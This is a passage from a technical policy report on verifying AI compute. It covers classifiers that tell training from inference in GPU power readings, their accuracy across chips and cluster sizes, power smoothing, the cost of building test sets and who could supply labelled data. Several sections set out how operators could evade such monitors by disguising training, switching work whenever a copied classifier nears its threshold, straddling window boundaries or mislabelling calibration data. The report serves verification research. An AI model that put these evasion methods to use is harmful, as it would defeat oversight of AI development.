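Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on each of nine GPU models after fitting it on the other eight. It made no errors on any model except the B200, where its accuracy was 99.8 per cent according to their table and 99.4 per cent according to their text. These scores are higher than the 98.2 per cent for the whole collection, so they probably leave out disguised training.

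Calibrating on a single chip model was much riskier. Classifiers fitted on one data-centre chip were more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but those fitted on one consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips. That is about the same as guessing, or worse, so the rules these classifiers had learned were misleading on the new chip.

For example, suppose that on a laptop chip with 6 GB of memory, training always uses more than 4 GB and inference always uses less. A classifier could learn that rule and label every laptop job correctly. On a B200, which has 192 GB, nearly every serious job uses more than 4 GB, so the same rule would label almost all inference as training. With eight chips in the calibration data, no fixed number of gigabytes or watts separates the two classes, so the classifier has to use patterns that hold on all eight, such as how regularly the power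 rises and falls.

When Rahman and Tajdari calibrated and tested their classifier on the laptop chip alone, using different workloads for each, accuracy was 95.1 per cent. When they calibrated it on the eight other chips instead, accuracy on the laptop chip was 100 per cent, probably because many of the same workloads ran on several GPUs and the classifier had already been calibrated on them. In these data, testing on new programs reduced accuracy more than testing on a new chip.

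The test was also easier than it sounds, because the nine NVIDIA chip models come from only four design generations, so most of them are similar to another model in the test.

| Generation | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 with 40 GB, A100 with 80 GB |
| Hopper | H100, H100 NVL, H200 |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 4050 laptop chip |
| Blackwell | RTX 5080, RTX 5090, B200 |

The calibration data included another chip of the same generation for every chip model except the laptop chip. For the B200, the only chips of the same generation were consumer chips, and the B200 was the only model with any errors.

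If the nine chips were independent trials, nine successes would still be compatible with the classifier failing on 28 per cent of new chips, by the formula for a record without errors. If only the four chip generations count as independent trials, the figure is 53 per cent. Researchers could imitate the arrival of a new generation by calibrating on Ampere and Hopper chips and testing on Blackwell ones. Rahman and Tajdari have the data for this test but don't report running it. Their data can't be used to test the classifier on AMD, Google or Huawei chips.

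A new generation of chips also arrives before anyone has recordings of it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has to choose power and cooling for new chips, such as NVIDIA's VR200, 6 to 12 months ahead. It often has no chip to measure, so it relies on simulations and limited figures from the manufacturer. If one of NVIDIA's largest customers has to plan this way, an outside monitor is unlikely to have labelled recordings when a new chip goes into service.

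The same chip can behave differently at different sites. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta first set its limit at 960 watts so that more chips could share the same power supply. After measuring real jobs, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts. The chip's memory speed stays constant as the limit falls from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, but is 15 per cent lower at 800 watts. Memory speed largely determines how long the optimizer update lasts, so a low enough limit would lengthen the update, which is the part of the signal that best identifies training.

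Meta also changes these limits while jobs are running. When a piece of power equipment nears its capacity, a control program lowers the limit on the GPUs that the equipment supplies. In one test, the GPUs stayed at the lower limit for six minutes after a one-minute surge. If some of the slowed GPUs belong to a larger training job, the job's other GPUs have to wait for them, so their power falls too. None of the labelled collections records changes like these, which come from the building, not the workload.

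### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

The largest labelled run used eight GPUs, and frontier jobs can be more than ten thousand times larger. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that one training job can use more than 100,000 GPUs. Meta's cluster has about 83,000 GB200s and a 150-megawatt power supply.

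A job's size changes its power signal because the GPUs in a large job each calculate on a share of the data, then all stop to combine their results. Choukse and colleagues found that a GPU's power can be close to its maximum while it calculates and close to idle while it waits. This cycle can last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job's size. A 30-second window might therefore contain thirty cycles of one job and one or two of another.

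A single GPU does not have to wait for other GPUs during training, so its power varies little. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured one A100 during training and found that each step changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370. For a large cluster, they assume a drop of around 30 per cent while the GPUs synchronise, based on published measurements. This supports Rahman and Tajdari's expectation that large runs will be distinctive, although Rahman and Tajdari's own recordings barely contain this drop.

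At this scale, a verifier might prefer one meter on a building's power supply to tens of thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated power readings. Their method looks for the regular beat of training, which they assume repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. In a real cluster the beat wanders, because GPUs overheat, network links get congested and every step has to wait for the slowest machine. The method therefore follows the beat as it moves:

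1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates in each narrow band of frequencies.
3. Give each band a contrast, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median for that frame.
4. Find the path through the frames with the best score.

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bands the path moves) / number of frames

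Suppose a beat is five times as strong as the median, which gives a contrast of 1.61, and moves by one band in every second frame. Its score is about 1.61 − 0.50 = 1.11. In the simulations, a threshold of about 0.91 produced false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run. The beat scores above that threshold, so the method would flag it.

It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the beat wandered widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the beat was steady, but only 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

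A simple meter is enough, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32 per cent, because averaging over a full cycle cancels out the rise and fall in power. Meta's power-control program averages its readings over seven seconds, so a verifier couldn't use those readings and would need its own meter.

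All these results come from a model of a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the model's training half on published measurements, but they had to devise the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. The threshold is therefore provisional, and they recommend resetting it at each site using readings known to contain no training.

A regular beat in power draw can also have causes other than training. Inference that processes large batches on a schedule could produce one, and the A100's power controller produces a slow oscillation whenever the load varies, whatever program is running.

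### Power smoothing

The power swings that make a large training run visible are also a nuisance to electricity companies. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), the industry first noticed them in 2023. Choukse and colleagues explain that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts and, at the wrong frequency, can make long transmission lines or turbine shafts resonate. In January 2019, a swing of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the grid, and a very large training job could produce a bigger swing.

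A utility may therefore limit how fast a data centre changes its demand and how much that demand fluctuates within a critical range, for example 0.1 to 20 cycles a second. Most of the fluctuation that Choukse and colleagues recorded from a training job was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. The proposed building meter searches for fluctuations between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, which is within the range that utilities want operators to suppress.

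Operators can smooth the power in several ways, which differ in what an inspector could still measure.

| Method | Expected effect at the GPU | Expected effect at the building's meter |
|---|---|---|
| Filler calculations during pauses | Smaller swings | Smaller swings |
| Minimum power and gradual changes, set in the GPU | Smaller swings | Smaller swings |
| Energy storage in the rack | Little change | Smaller swings |

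Meta runs a small filler program that does meaningless arithmetic whenever the real job leaves a GPU idle, and it can add nearly 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster and reduced performance by less than 3 per cent. A similar program from Microsoft slowed the main job by less than 5 per cent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another, which the company has tested on real training jobs.

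Hardware can do some of this smoothing too. NVIDIA's GB200 has a programmable minimum power and limits on how quickly its power can change. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a later system that combines a power cap, energy storage and deliberate burning of power. Oracle objects that the smoothing built into some NVIDIA racks lasts only one or two years, depending on use. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) presents supercapacitors as a better fit than batteries for swings shorter than a second, because they tolerate very frequent charging.

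Neither collection of labelled recordings lists any training with smoothed power draw, so nobody knows how much smoothing would hurt the classifiers. It would probably hurt the current-probe classifier more, because filler work or a minimum power level would make the dip during the optimizer update shallower. The telemetry classifier also uses readings such as memory use, which smoothing shouldn't change much.

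Smoothing weakens the signal much as a cavity weakens the seismic waves from a decoupled explosion, but honest operators have a good reason to use it. It protects the grid, so a treaty could hardly ban it. For energy storage, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the storage and the chips. Metering the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with training. Neither position helps against filler, because filler acts inside the chip.

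A constantly high, flat power reading might itself become a sign of training. According to the Uptime Institute, inference doesn't cause the facility-wide power fluctuations that training does, so an operator that only serves customers has less reason to smooth its power draw. But a company that uses the same GPUs for training and inference might leave smoothing on all the time. A monitor would need recordings of both workloads with smoothing on to find out whether they differ.

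### Software changes on the same chip

Software can change the signal without any change of chip. One way to see this is through arithmetic intensity, or calculations per byte moved. When a model processes a batch of tokens, the chip fetches each parameter and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. If fetching parameters accounts for most of the memory traffic, then:

arithmetic intensity ≈ 2 × tokens processed together / bytes per parameter

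| Work | Tokens together | Bytes per parameter | Calculations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers for 32 users | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| The same, at lower precision | 32 | 1 | 64 |
| Reading a 512-token prompt | 512 | 2 | 512 |
| The same, at lower precision | 512 | 1 | 1,024 |

The formula does not include the purpose of the work. Reading a long prompt can have the same intensity as the forward pass of training on a batch of the same size, which is why so many of Rahman and Tajdari's 286 inference set-ups on the H100 fell within training's range. The 286 included 115 with language models reading prompts, 95 with image networks, and 18 that changed only the numerical precision. Prompt reading at full precision matched training almost exactly. Generating answers, which they tried in 30 set-ups, stayed limited by memory speed.

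Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bytes, so it moves a workload along this scale without changing the task. It can also shorten the optimizer update. The earlier estimate of 33 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion parameters was based on the chip moving 20 bytes per parameter. If new software moved only 10 bytes per parameter, the update would take about 17 milliseconds. A classifier fitted on the older software would then be tuned to a dip twice as long as the actual one.

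Reinforcement learning mixes the two classes within a single job. Suppose a GPU spends eight minutes of every ten generating answers and two minutes updating the model. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied, their classifier would flag about 22 per cent of its windows:

0.2 × 98.9% + 0.8 × 3.06% ≈ 22%

The classifier would flag about 3 per cent of an ordinary inference server's windows, so a monitor could spot the difference over several hours, provided its rule didn't require most windows to look like training. The problem is worse if separate GPUs do the generating. If those GPUs made up 80 per cent of the job, a monitor that counted only the GPUs flagged as training would underestimate the job's size by a factor of five. For a rule with a computing threshold, that undercount could matter more than the classifier's accuracy.

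*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, but it offers no measurements of this. In the programs Rahman and Tajdari ran, patterns over time separated the two even where arithmetic intensity did not. But those programs included no reinforcement learning, which is the best reason to take the warning seriously.

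Smaller changes can cause errors too. Kimpson gave an outlier detector a few minutes of recordings of one inference program, all from a single day, as its reference. The detector flagged 29 per cent of recordings of inference from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the original run, although the GPU and the probe were the same throughout. With a reference recorded over several days, it raised false alarms on only 0.6 per cent of inference windows.

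Kimpson also fitted a classifier to 300 new recordings that followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design. It did well on recordings of that kind. On Kimpson's own workloads, which used a much smaller language model, it flagged every window of prompt reading and detected only 0.6 per cent of the hardest disguised run. Both sets of recordings were made with the same GPU and probe, so the difference must come from the workloads or from drift between sessions. A classifier that does well on new chips may therefore still fail on new programs.

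### Detection rates for disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other kinds of work, then refitted the classifier on the new examples. They used 20 kinds of disguise in total. In the fifth round, the attacker had also studied the classifier from the fourth.

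| Round | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after refitting without that kind | Detected after refitting with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attacker knew the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

For kinds of disguise left out of the calibration, detection averaged 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when attackers who knew the classifier are included. The worst case was 42.6 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp quote the average as 98.2 per cent, which is the classifier's overall accuracy in the main test.

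The average gives every kind of disguise equal weight, but an operator with something to hide would try to choose the most effective one, so the low detection rates are a better guide to what such an operator could achieve. Five of the 20 kinds had detection rates below 90 per cent. The most effective cut detection to 59.1 per cent, even without using knowledge of the classifier.

The results from the previous round's classifier are also informative because that classifier was built before the disguises it was tested on, as a monitor's classifier always is when someone invents a new disguise. In the held-out test, by contrast, the calibration data usually included other disguises from the same round, some of them very similar to the one being tested.

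The classifier detected multi-GPU disguises at least 99.6 per cent of the time once it had been trained on other examples. This is encouraging because any frontier run needs many GPUs, but these disguises used no more than eight, all in one machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four kinds of disguise on their H200. A classifier fitted only on ordinary recordings detected one kind every time, but detected the hardest kind to spot only 30–74 per cent of the time. For each kind, they then added recordings of the other three to the data used for fitting. With these added, the classifier detected three of the kinds at least 99 per cent of the time and the hardest 48–88 per cent of the time. Both ranges are 95 per cent intervals over the 17 AI models.

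They then added a rule that checks directly for the dip from an optimizer update, and detection of the hardest kind rose to 98–100 per cent. This figure isn't a held-out result in the same sense, because they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had beaten the classifier. They also set its threshold to add no false alarms on their own recordings, but the rule did add some when they set the threshold on one group of recordings and checked it on others.

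In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested the building meter against eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the method detected training in at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings. The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73 per cent of recordings. Combining a day's 288 recordings caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise, with a false alarm on about one day in a thousand. Longer observation would not have helped with most of the runs it missed, because a run that is hard to detect in one recording tends to be hard to detect in the next.

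### The price of a disguise

Disguise also slows training. On the H200, Gargiulo and Kulp found that it cut the amount of training done per second by 28 to 69 per cent, which makes a job take 1.4 to about 3.3 times as long. If disguised, the 90-day run on 32,000 GPUs described earlier would take between 125 and 293 days, or need up to about 104,000 GPUs to finish on time.

The most effective disguise against the building meter didn't slow the GPUs, but it made the model learn less from each example, so training needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same quality. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters, and the increase could be larger or smaller for a frontier model.

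The extra chips and time needed to disguise a training run would matter a great deal to a company in a commercial race, but less to a government with spare chips and no deadline. These demands can discourage secret training, but they don't raise the chance of detecting a run whose operator is willing to meet them.

Some disguises can also be detected from power use outside the GPU. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug test, the rest of the desktop drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180–230 watts during four kinds of disguise, which made the computer's main processor work harder. GPU telemetry did not show this increase. The result supports using more than one instrument, although an extra hundred watts or so would be much harder to notice in a server with eight large GPUs.

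### What recalibration restores

When Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the calibration data, the detection rate for that disguise rose to 100 per cent in every case. Gargiulo and Kulp got similar results, even on AI models that were not in the calibration data. Their detection rate was 100 per cent for three kinds of disguise and 86–100 per cent for the hardest. The same method should work for new chips and new software, as long as someone can make labelled recordings of them.

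Disguise differs from new hardware and software because the monitor gets no example of a disguise that is defeating its classifier. The researchers could refit their classifier after each round because they had invented the disguises and knew which runs used them. An operator who trains in secret has no reason to provide a recording, so the monitor could not recalibrate until a leak or an inspection revealed the disguise, or its own staff happened to guess it.

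For the same reason, error rates measured on known disguises can't be assumed to hold for an unknown one. The 20 kinds are the ones that two researchers thought of, not a random sample of all possible disguises. If they were a random sample, five results below 90 per cent would suggest that between 9 and 49 per cent of all disguises push the result below that level. The next disguise will come from somebody who may have read their paper and is looking for a gap in the list, so the classifier's miss rate on it could be far higher than on the known ones.

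Kimpson's outlier detector avoids this problem because it is trained only on what the operator has declared. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. But the margin was thin, since windows in the hardest disguised run scored as low as 0.658 and the uncertainty in the threshold extended up to 0.641. Kimpson also didn't test the kind of disguise that worked best in the two earlier studies.

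The outlier detector also has to be recalibrated with new recordings whenever the declared work changes, and a careless update can disable it. In one test, Kimpson fitted the detector on recordings of a model generating answers, then set the threshold using recordings of both that work and an idle GPU. The detector scored the idle recordings as unusual, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. It then missed all 188 episodes, but because it raised no false alarms, it would have seemed to be working perfectly.

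A monitor can check for this by running some known training and seeing whether the detector flags it. The faulty detector flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so a single check would have exposed it. But when Kimpson contaminated the threshold data with a little training, the detector still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training and entirely missed the disguised run that was hardest to detect. To catch that fault, the monitor would have to test the detector on training disguised in a similar way, which would require guessing the disguise.

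## The workload data a monitor would need, and who could supply them

To refit a classifier, reset its threshold or test it on known training runs, a monitor needs recordings whose labels it can trust. Collecting them involves both of the open problems that Reuel and colleagues list. The recordings must be good enough to fit a classifier, and someone other than the supplier must be able to check the labels.

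### What a usable record contains

Power readings labeled "training" are of little use if nobody knows which chip, software and instrument produced them. A fuller record might look like this invented example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Workload class | Fine-tuning of all parameters |
| Model | Language model, 70 billion parameters |
| Processors | 64 H100s in 16 machines |
| Software | Version numbers of the driver, AI library and training program |
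| Power settings | Limit of 700 watts per GPU, no smoothing |
| Instrument | Current probe on each GPU, 200,000 samples a second, no filter |
| Place and date | Site 3, 14 October 2026, second session |
| Job identifier | Job 118, all 720 five-second windows |
| Evidence for the label | An inspector loaded the program and watched the run |

The workload class should name the specific activity, because studies disagree on whether fine-tuning counts as training, and a treaty might draw the line somewhere else. With specific names, a monitor can sort old recordings into new categories without repeating the runs. For reinforcement learning, the record should also state which GPUs generated answers and which updated the model.

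Small details of the instrument can greatly affect the data. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to follow, and these show up in the data as slower fluctuations. When the chip was running a training workload, they added at most 0.32 per cent to the variance of the signal, but on an idle chip, where the real signal is weak, they could have added up to 13 times the real signal's variance. A classifier fitted on those idle recordings might fail on recordings from a filtered instrument, even if the chip was doing the same thing.

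The last field needs its own scale. Seismic catalogues include grades for how accurately an event was located, but these don't indicate whether it was an explosion. A workload archive could avoid confusing the two by grading the label separately from the measurement. Runs that the monitor's own staff loaded and watched would get the top grade. Runs that an operator declared and the monitor later checked would rank second, and runs that rest on the operator's word alone would rank third. Jobs whose type somebody inferred from the cluster's purpose, like most of those in the commercial logs, would rank last.

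### Fitting data and a secret test set

The data used to fit a classifier should be plentiful and varied. Repeated runs and a few weak labels do limited harm in these data, and researchers make faster progress if the data are public. A test set can be much smaller, but its runs must be independent of one another, have top-grade labels, and be unknown to whoever built the classifier.

An independent body could hold the test set. Developers would send it their classifiers, and it would report error rates for each class, chip and cluster size without revealing the results for individual runs.

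Even those reports reveal some information about the test runs. A classifier with a true error rate of 5 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of classifying 60 independent runs correctly. If a team submitted 20 equally good versions whose errors were unrelated, there would be about a 61 per cent chance of at least one perfect score. Real versions would make many of the same errors, so the true figure would be lower, but the team could still choose a version that scored well by luck. The body should therefore limit the number of submissions and replace the test runs from time to time. It should also take runs from several suppliers, because each supplier knows what it contributed.

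### An illustrative count of test runs

The size of a test set depends on how finely a monitor divides workloads, chips and cluster sizes. Suppose it tests four classes of work (ordinary training, reinforcement learning, inference and non-AI computing) on six chip families at three cluster sizes (8, 1,000 and 32,000 chips). That gives 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 combinations, or cells. By the 3/n rule, 60 independent runs without an error put the error rate in a cell below about 5 per cent. Filling every cell would take 72 × 60 = 4,320 runs, and each new chip family would add 4 × 3 × 60 = 720.

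The cost is very uneven. If every run lasts an hour and a chip costs an assumed $2 an hour, it comes to the following:

| Chips in each run | Runs | Chip-hours | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,440 | 11,520 | $23,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,440 | 1.44 million | $2.9 million |
| 32,000 | 1,440 | 46 million | $92 million |

A university could afford the small cells. The largest cells account for 97 per cent of the computing, but they would use only two-thirds as much as one 90-day training run on 32,000 chips. A frontier training run may need more chips than that. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use.

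A bigger obstacle than money is that a staged one-hour job would miss most of the restarts, tests and changes of settings that occur in a run lasting months. Sixty hours from one real run wouldn't help much either, because for this purpose they count as little more than one trial. Sixty complete 90-day runs would take about 4 billion chip-hours for one cell, which no monitor could buy. A monitor would have to record runs that developers were making anyway, and there may be only a handful of those on each chip family. If a classifier made no errors on five runs, its true miss rate could still be 45 per cent.

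A monitor could start with one run in each cell. Those 72 runs would reveal any cell where the classifier always fails, but would miss about half of the cells where it fails half the time. The monitor could then spend most of its budget on the cells where errors appeared and on those that inspectors would encounter most often.

The 5 per cent bound is also too loose for harmless work, because when training is rare, half of all flags can be wrong even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A 1 per cent bound requires 299 clean runs per cell, or 10,764 for the 36 cells of inference and non-AI computing. Testing Rahman and Tajdari's 20 kinds of disguise on every chip family and cluster size would take another 21,600 runs at 60 per cell, and would not cover disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

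### Who could supply the runs

No single supplier could fill all the cells.

| Supplier | Best contribution | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Readings from real customers' jobs | Reliable labels |
| AI developers | Frontier-scale training and reinforcement learning | Independence |
| Chip makers | Recordings of new chips before release | Knowledge of customers' work |
| Universities and national laboratories | Public runs that others can repeat | Frontier scale, commercial software |
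| Independent test beds | Watched runs, disguises, outside instruments | Large clusters |
| States | Access that companies would not give voluntarily | Anything a state wants to hide |

**Cloud providers** already have many of the measurements in their billing, power and network records. Heim and colleagues found that some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers have readings from a great many real jobs but few reliable labels, because they normally can't see a customer's code or data.

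To get labelled data, Heim and colleagues suggest that each provider run or simulate workloads on every hardware configuration it offers that could train a frontier model. Providers with similar hardware could then pool their recordings. This would cover more chips and larger clusters than a university can, but Heim and colleagues warn that researchers who run their own jobs tend to use more standardised software and data than real customers do. Customers' declarations would add more variety, but the labels would be less reliable.

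Providers have a commercial reason to help, because a better classifier would mean fewer honest customers wrongly reported to a regulator. They already share some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud. But even readings that contain no code can reveal something about a customer's work, so providers would need clear terms on what they collect and who sees it. Many of the largest providers are AI developers themselves or have close partnerships with one, which makes them less independent than they look.

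Some providers have also published request logs, which could help supply data on inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) lists a Microsoft log of more than 44 million requests to language models over nine days, and another of more than 10 million requests over 213 days. Neither log includes detailed power readings, but a laboratory could send requests to its own model at the logged times and record the chips' power draw. The labels would be certain and the traffic realistic, so these recordings would partly fill the gap in data on commercial inference.

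**AI developers** are the only source of data on real frontier training runs, and on the large reinforcement-learning jobs that the existing collections lack. They are also the parties a monitor would watch. An honest developer has a reason to contribute data on its unusual but harmless jobs, since a classifier built without data on them may wrongly flag them. It would also want its rivals' work monitored well.

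Secrecy is the usual objection to asking developers for recordings. Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose data on how their facilities operate. A group of these companies did publish a power profile of a large training run, but it covered only a few minutes and gave power on a relative scale instead of in watts. The missing wattage may matter less than it seems, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier does not use the absolute strength of the signal, and neither does the part of Rahman and Tajdari's that separates training from inference. A developer could therefore supply useful recordings without revealing the scale of its power use, provided they were much longer than the published profile.

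**Chip makers** could help most by supplying data early, because they have working samples of a new chip before it enters service and could run a standard set of jobs on them. They also know what the chip can measure about itself. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and traffic over NVLink, which Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings left out. But the counters were designed for debugging, so a hostile operator may be able to interfere with them.

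O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that could securely report how much computing a job used and how many processors were connected, which would make those two fields of a record much harder to falsify. They also consider reports of the training techniques used, which would be closer to a workload label, but say the whole approach needs more research. Chip makers might benefit if governments that could monitor chips became more willing to allow exports, or if the reports helped chip makers stop customers from using cheap gaming chips for AI training against the terms of sale. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering on a chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use, which is too slow for a monitor that needs data soon.

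**Universities and national laboratories** have the fewest reasons to hide their results. Vercellino and colleagues at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado recorded the power draw of H100s ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and published the recordings. Their largest jobs used 16 machines with 64 GPUs, eight times as many GPUs as Rahman and Tajdari's largest.

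These recordings also show events that do not appear in very short runs. The training jobs lasted from about 24 minutes to several hours. When 64 GPUs trained an image generator, their power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts as the program paused to test the model's output. The team used standard benchmarks and repeated the jobs, so other laboratories can try to reproduce the results. However, repeats of one benchmark add little to the number of independent runs, and the readings came from software on the machines. None of the jobs was disguised, and 64 GPUs is far fewer than 32,000.

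Independent test beds can provide outside instruments and people whose job is to defeat the monitor, both of which ordinary laboratories usually lack. Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, hosted the H200s that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s and lists power analysis among the company's other projects.

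Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes another test bed, which starts with two H100 servers of eight GPUs each. A team at the host institute tries to break a system that checks claims, such as that a cluster ran only inference during a certain period. Lucid doesn't review the team's test plan in advance, and both sides agree before testing to publish the results even if they are negative. This arrangement is good because a company that develops verification systems would otherwise have a reason to choose easy tests.

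Both companies stand to gain if governments adopt verification. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, admits this and urges the British government to start by joining existing projects through its AI Security Institute. Public funding could also pay for a second laboratory to repeat the current-probe measurements, since neither published set has recordings from more than one GPU.

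States could order companies to contribute workload data, or offer access to their own clusters in exchange for access to another country's. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar trade in 1988, when each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests. Some governments have required developers to report large training runs, but Ansari points out that the American, European and British systems all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

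Two states could obtain some of the most expensive data by exchanging declared runs. Each might run a few large jobs on every chip family it uses, with the other's inspectors and instruments present. Each would probably exclude its military clusters and could withhold its best methods of disguising workloads.

### Mislabelled and unrepresentative runs

A supplier that expects to cheat later can corrupt the calibration data, most easily by labelling training as inference. Kimpson tested this on the outlier detector. When full fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of the recordings used for fitting, the detector flagged no part of a separate full fine-tuning run. For the training run that was hardest to tell from inference, the median detection rate reached zero only when training made up about 60 per cent of the fitting data.

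Honest mistakes in the data tend to be noticed because they cause false alarms. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the declared work, the detector flagged every window of it. An operator in that position would complain, and the monitor would add the missing recordings. Nobody complains when a false label makes the detector miss training, so operators' complaints will make the data more complete but won't remove false labels.

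A supplier can also bias the calibration with labels that are all true. Suppose a monitor sets its threshold so that 95 of 100 declared inference runs fall below it. If the supplier makes six of those runs look as much like training as it can, perhaps by processing requests in large regular batches, the threshold will have to rise above at least one of them. An inspector who checked the labels would find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from letting the supplier choose the runs.

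Watched runs, in which the monitor's staff would load a known program onto the machines, make sure nothing else was running, and record the result with their own instrument, are the best protection against false labels. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, which is a recording from a warhead that is supposed to be real. The hard part is proving that the template warhead is authentic. A recording of declared inference has the same weakness unless someone can rule out hidden training at the time.

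Inspectors who can't watch everything can check a random sample. In Kimpson's test of a contaminated threshold, 18 of the 358 windows were training. An inspector who checked 59 windows at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Random selection also deals with the unrepresentative runs, as long as the inspector picks from all the operator's jobs and not from a list the operator has prepared.

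The inspector then needs to find out what ran during a chosen window. One option is to rerun the declared job and compare the outputs. A match shows that the job took place, but the same chip could also have been training another model during the window. To rule that out, the inspector would have to compare the time and power the job needs with what the chip actually used. Kimpson cites related work in which rerunning declared jobs greatly tightened the limit that power readings place on hidden computing.

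A monitor can also check a supplier's data with outside instruments and by rerunning programs at an independent test bed. If a probe and the chip's own telemetry disagree about when a job started or how its power changed, someone may have altered the telemetry. If the same program produces a very different recording at the test bed, either the label is wrong or the two sites differ in some unrecorded way. Smaller differences are weak evidence, because recordings of the same program can vary from day to day. Slight distortions by a supplier might therefore go undetected, as slightly understated nuclear yields could have.

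### When to refresh the data

A new chip family needs new recordings before it enters service, or at least before inspectors rely on results from it. Other changes call for smaller updates:

- a new version of the software that trains or serves models;
- new power limits or a new method of smoothing;
- a new kind of declared work;
- the discovery of a disguise.

Some drift has no obvious cause. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1 per cent of the recordings of an idle GPU on one day and 9 per cent on the next. A monitor should spread its recordings over several days and repeat a small set of known jobs at regular intervals, perhaps every month. If the error rate on those jobs rises, the monitor can investigate without waiting for an announced change.

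Kimpson and colleagues propose setting a threshold for a building's power meter, which requires local readings taken while no training is running. In a working data centre, the operator may be the only one who knows when that is. The safest time to record these readings would be when the building is new and inspectors can control every job, but they will go out of date as the site's normal work changes.

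Each refresh also gives the operator another chance to add false labels. If a monitor always fits its detector to the latest declared work, an operator could add a little more training each time until the detector no longer flagged it. The monitor should therefore keep its old recordings of watched training, including disguised training, and test every new version of the detector on them before using it. It should also keep old recordings of harmless work, because old chips and software stay in service long after newer ones arrive.

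### Open data and evasion

Publishing all this might help people who want to hide training. Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round shows how much an attacker can do with a copy of the classifier. In one disguise, the attacker ran the copy during the job and switched from training to other work whenever the copy's probability of training reached 0.30. In another, the attacker placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. The best of these tactics escaped detection 94 per cent of the time.

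A facility's own records could also help an attacker. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a monitor list the harmless rhythms in each building's power draw, such as those from a chip's power controller, and discount signals that match them. They point out that an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one of those rhythms.

The case for openness is that outsiders find faults the developers missed. Gargiulo and Kulp published their classifiers and their recordings of disguised training in September 2026, partly so that others could develop better disguises. By late November, Kimpson had run the classifiers on new recordings and found that one of them flags all ordinary prompt reading. In use, that fault could have produced a false alarm on almost every busy inference server. Rahman and Tajdari also invite others to attack their classifier and publish the methods that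 work.

Keeping the data secret would also do little to stop the most capable evaders. A government or large AI company can rent the same chips, make its own recordings and fit a similar classifier to practise against. Public data would save it some time and money, but how much is unclear, because the attacker in the fifth round had the classifier itself and recordings alone should be less useful.

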